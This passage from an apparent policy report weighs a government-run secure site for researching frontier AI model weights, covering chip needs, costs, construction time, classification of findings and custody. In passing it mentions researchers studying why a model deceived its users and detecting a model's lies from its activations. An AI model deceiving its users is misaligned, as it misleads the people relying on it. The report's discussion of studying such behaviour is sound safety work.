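Fine-tuning needs more. One common method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added set of numbers, called an adapter. At two bytes per parameter, the model then needs slightly more than two terabytes. Changing every parameter usually takes about 16 bytes for each: two for the parameter, two for its gradient and 12 for the records that the training algorithm keeps. These are the approximate minimum numbers of chips:

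| Task | One trillion parameters, 80 GB chips | One trillion parameters, 288 GB chips | Five trillion parameters, 80 GB chips | Five trillion parameters, 288 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | 13 | 4 | 63 | 18 |
| Fine-tune with an adapter | 25 | 7 | 125 | 35 |
| Fine-tune every parameter | 200 | 56 | 1,000 | 278 |

A real site would need more than the minimum, because long prompts and stored activations also take up memory. Developers do not publish the size of their best models, so five trillion parameters is only an illustration.

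The CAISI+ memo cites an estimate that a cluster for evaluating frontier models would need 128 to 512 chips. By the calculation above, 512 of the newer chips could run and fully fine-tune a five-trillion-parameter model, but could do little else at the same time. Several researchers could work at once if they used adapters. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024, so a research site needs far less computing power than a developer.

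The chips are also unlikely to make the project unaffordable. If each cost $40,000 with its share of a server, 512 would cost about $20 million, a small part of the CAISI+ budget. In standard servers, 512 H100s draw about 650 kilowatts at full load, excluding cooling, and an existing laboratory could plausibly supply that much power. The Venado supercomputer already has five times as many AI chips, though it is used for other work.

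### Building for models that do not exist yet

Nobody is known to have built an SL5 site, so there is no reliable estimate of how long construction would take. The CAISI+ plan allowed 12 to 18 months before construction began and projected that the site would be working soon afterwards. This looks optimistic, since Microsoft, which already ran data centres, needed 18 months to put GPT-4 in an isolated cloud.

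The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that including security features from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and is sometimes necessary. Converting an old building might save time, but a room with the right locks may lack, for example, radio shielding or enough cooling for racks inside a shielded enclosure.

American companies release a leading model every few months, according to the Carnegie Endowment. If a site took two years to build and a new model appeared every four months, six models would come out before it opened. The project could still be worthwhile, because the site would not be built for any particular model. RAND expects its design to keep weights secure for five years of operation, during which about 15 models would come out at that rate.

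The greater difficulty, as at Los Alamos, is the time it takes to bring in each model. A three-month delay would give researchers the latest model for only one month in every four, while a three-week delay would give them more than three months. A new architecture might also require changes to software that RAND's design fixes in advance. A government that builds a site should therefore agree on deliveries and prepare the software before a model is finished.

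Older models can still be useful for safety research. A team could spend a year learning why a model deceived its users, and the answer might apply to its successors. But a government cannot rely on that kind of research to judge whether a company should release a new model next month.

### What researchers could publish

The laboratory's findings about the developer's weights may be classified even if the weights are not. Government researchers produce those findings, so officials can classify any that meet the conditions in Executive Order 13526. A report on how to make a model design a weapon would probably qualify, but a general method for detecting a model's lies from its activations probably would not.

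The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. They may not classify basic scientific research unless it is clearly connected to national security. But officials make the first judgment in private, and outsiders may struggle to challenge a decision about a report they have never seen.

Even unclassified findings can be hard to publish. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and a paper on a model's internals could reveal its architecture. Staff with access to the most closely held intelligence must also submit related writing for review before publishing it.

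The government's recent record gives researchers reason to worry that it might keep a site's findings secret. The NNSA's tests for nuclear risks led to a public safeguard on Claude, but the findings stayed secret, and White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. If a site found a fault that several companies' models might share, secrecy could leave the other companies unable to fix it. Academics also could not repeat the work or find mistakes in it.

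A site could avoid some of this by separating methods from results. Researchers could demonstrate a new method on an open-weight model and publish everything, then apply it to the frontier model at the site. The agreement with the developer could give reviewers 30 days to remove weapons details or trade secrets from findings about that model, and require a written reason for each deletion. A congressional committee with access to classified information could receive the full version. These rules would need to be in place before the research produced any embarrassing findings.

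### Who should have custody

Critics of government secrecy, such as Protect Democracy, already object that the executive branch has too much control over who gets new models. A research site would add to that power, because officials could hold the country's most capable models, know their weaknesses and decide what the public learned about both.

The CAISI+ memo shows how research could become tied to that power. The centre's director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. This would get urgent warnings to the right people quickly, but it could also add to the wariness developers have felt since the export-control order of June 2026. The memo includes some checks, such as annual reports to Congress and an independent review after three years, but separating the laboratory more clearly from the officials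 who give emergency advice would help more.

Supporters of a government site reply that companies have too much control now. The CAISI+ memo argues that companies' reports about themselves cannot replace sustained, independent assessment. Nevo adds that a company suffers only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and loses ground to competitors if it spends heavily on security and they do not. The Institute for Progress fears that a company that automated its own research could build models far ahead of anything the public had and gain dangerous economic or political power. It would then matter a great deal whether anyone outside the company could examine those models.

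OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists secure computing environments and classified expertise among federal capabilities that no private company can replicate. The research paper *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also argues that the private sector may be unable to secure very powerful AI. These are good reasons for the government to help protect and test models, but they do not show that it needs its own copy of the weights, since it could give the same help at a developer's site.

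The argument for government custody of model weights is strongest if developers can refuse access or end it when research becomes uncomfortable for them. A law guaranteeing access to the developer's enclave could also prevent developers from doing this, but Congress would have to pass it and someone would have to enforce it. Even with its own site, the government would need a contract or a law to obtain the next model.

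If the government kept a copy of the weights, a federally funded research centre would be a better custodian than an intelligence agency. The centre would not need the developer's money, and it would have less reason to use the model for spying. It would still depend on its sponsoring agency, so the choice of sponsor would matter. A defence sponsor could offer strong security but might keep more findings secret, while a science agency might publish more but need help to protect the weights.
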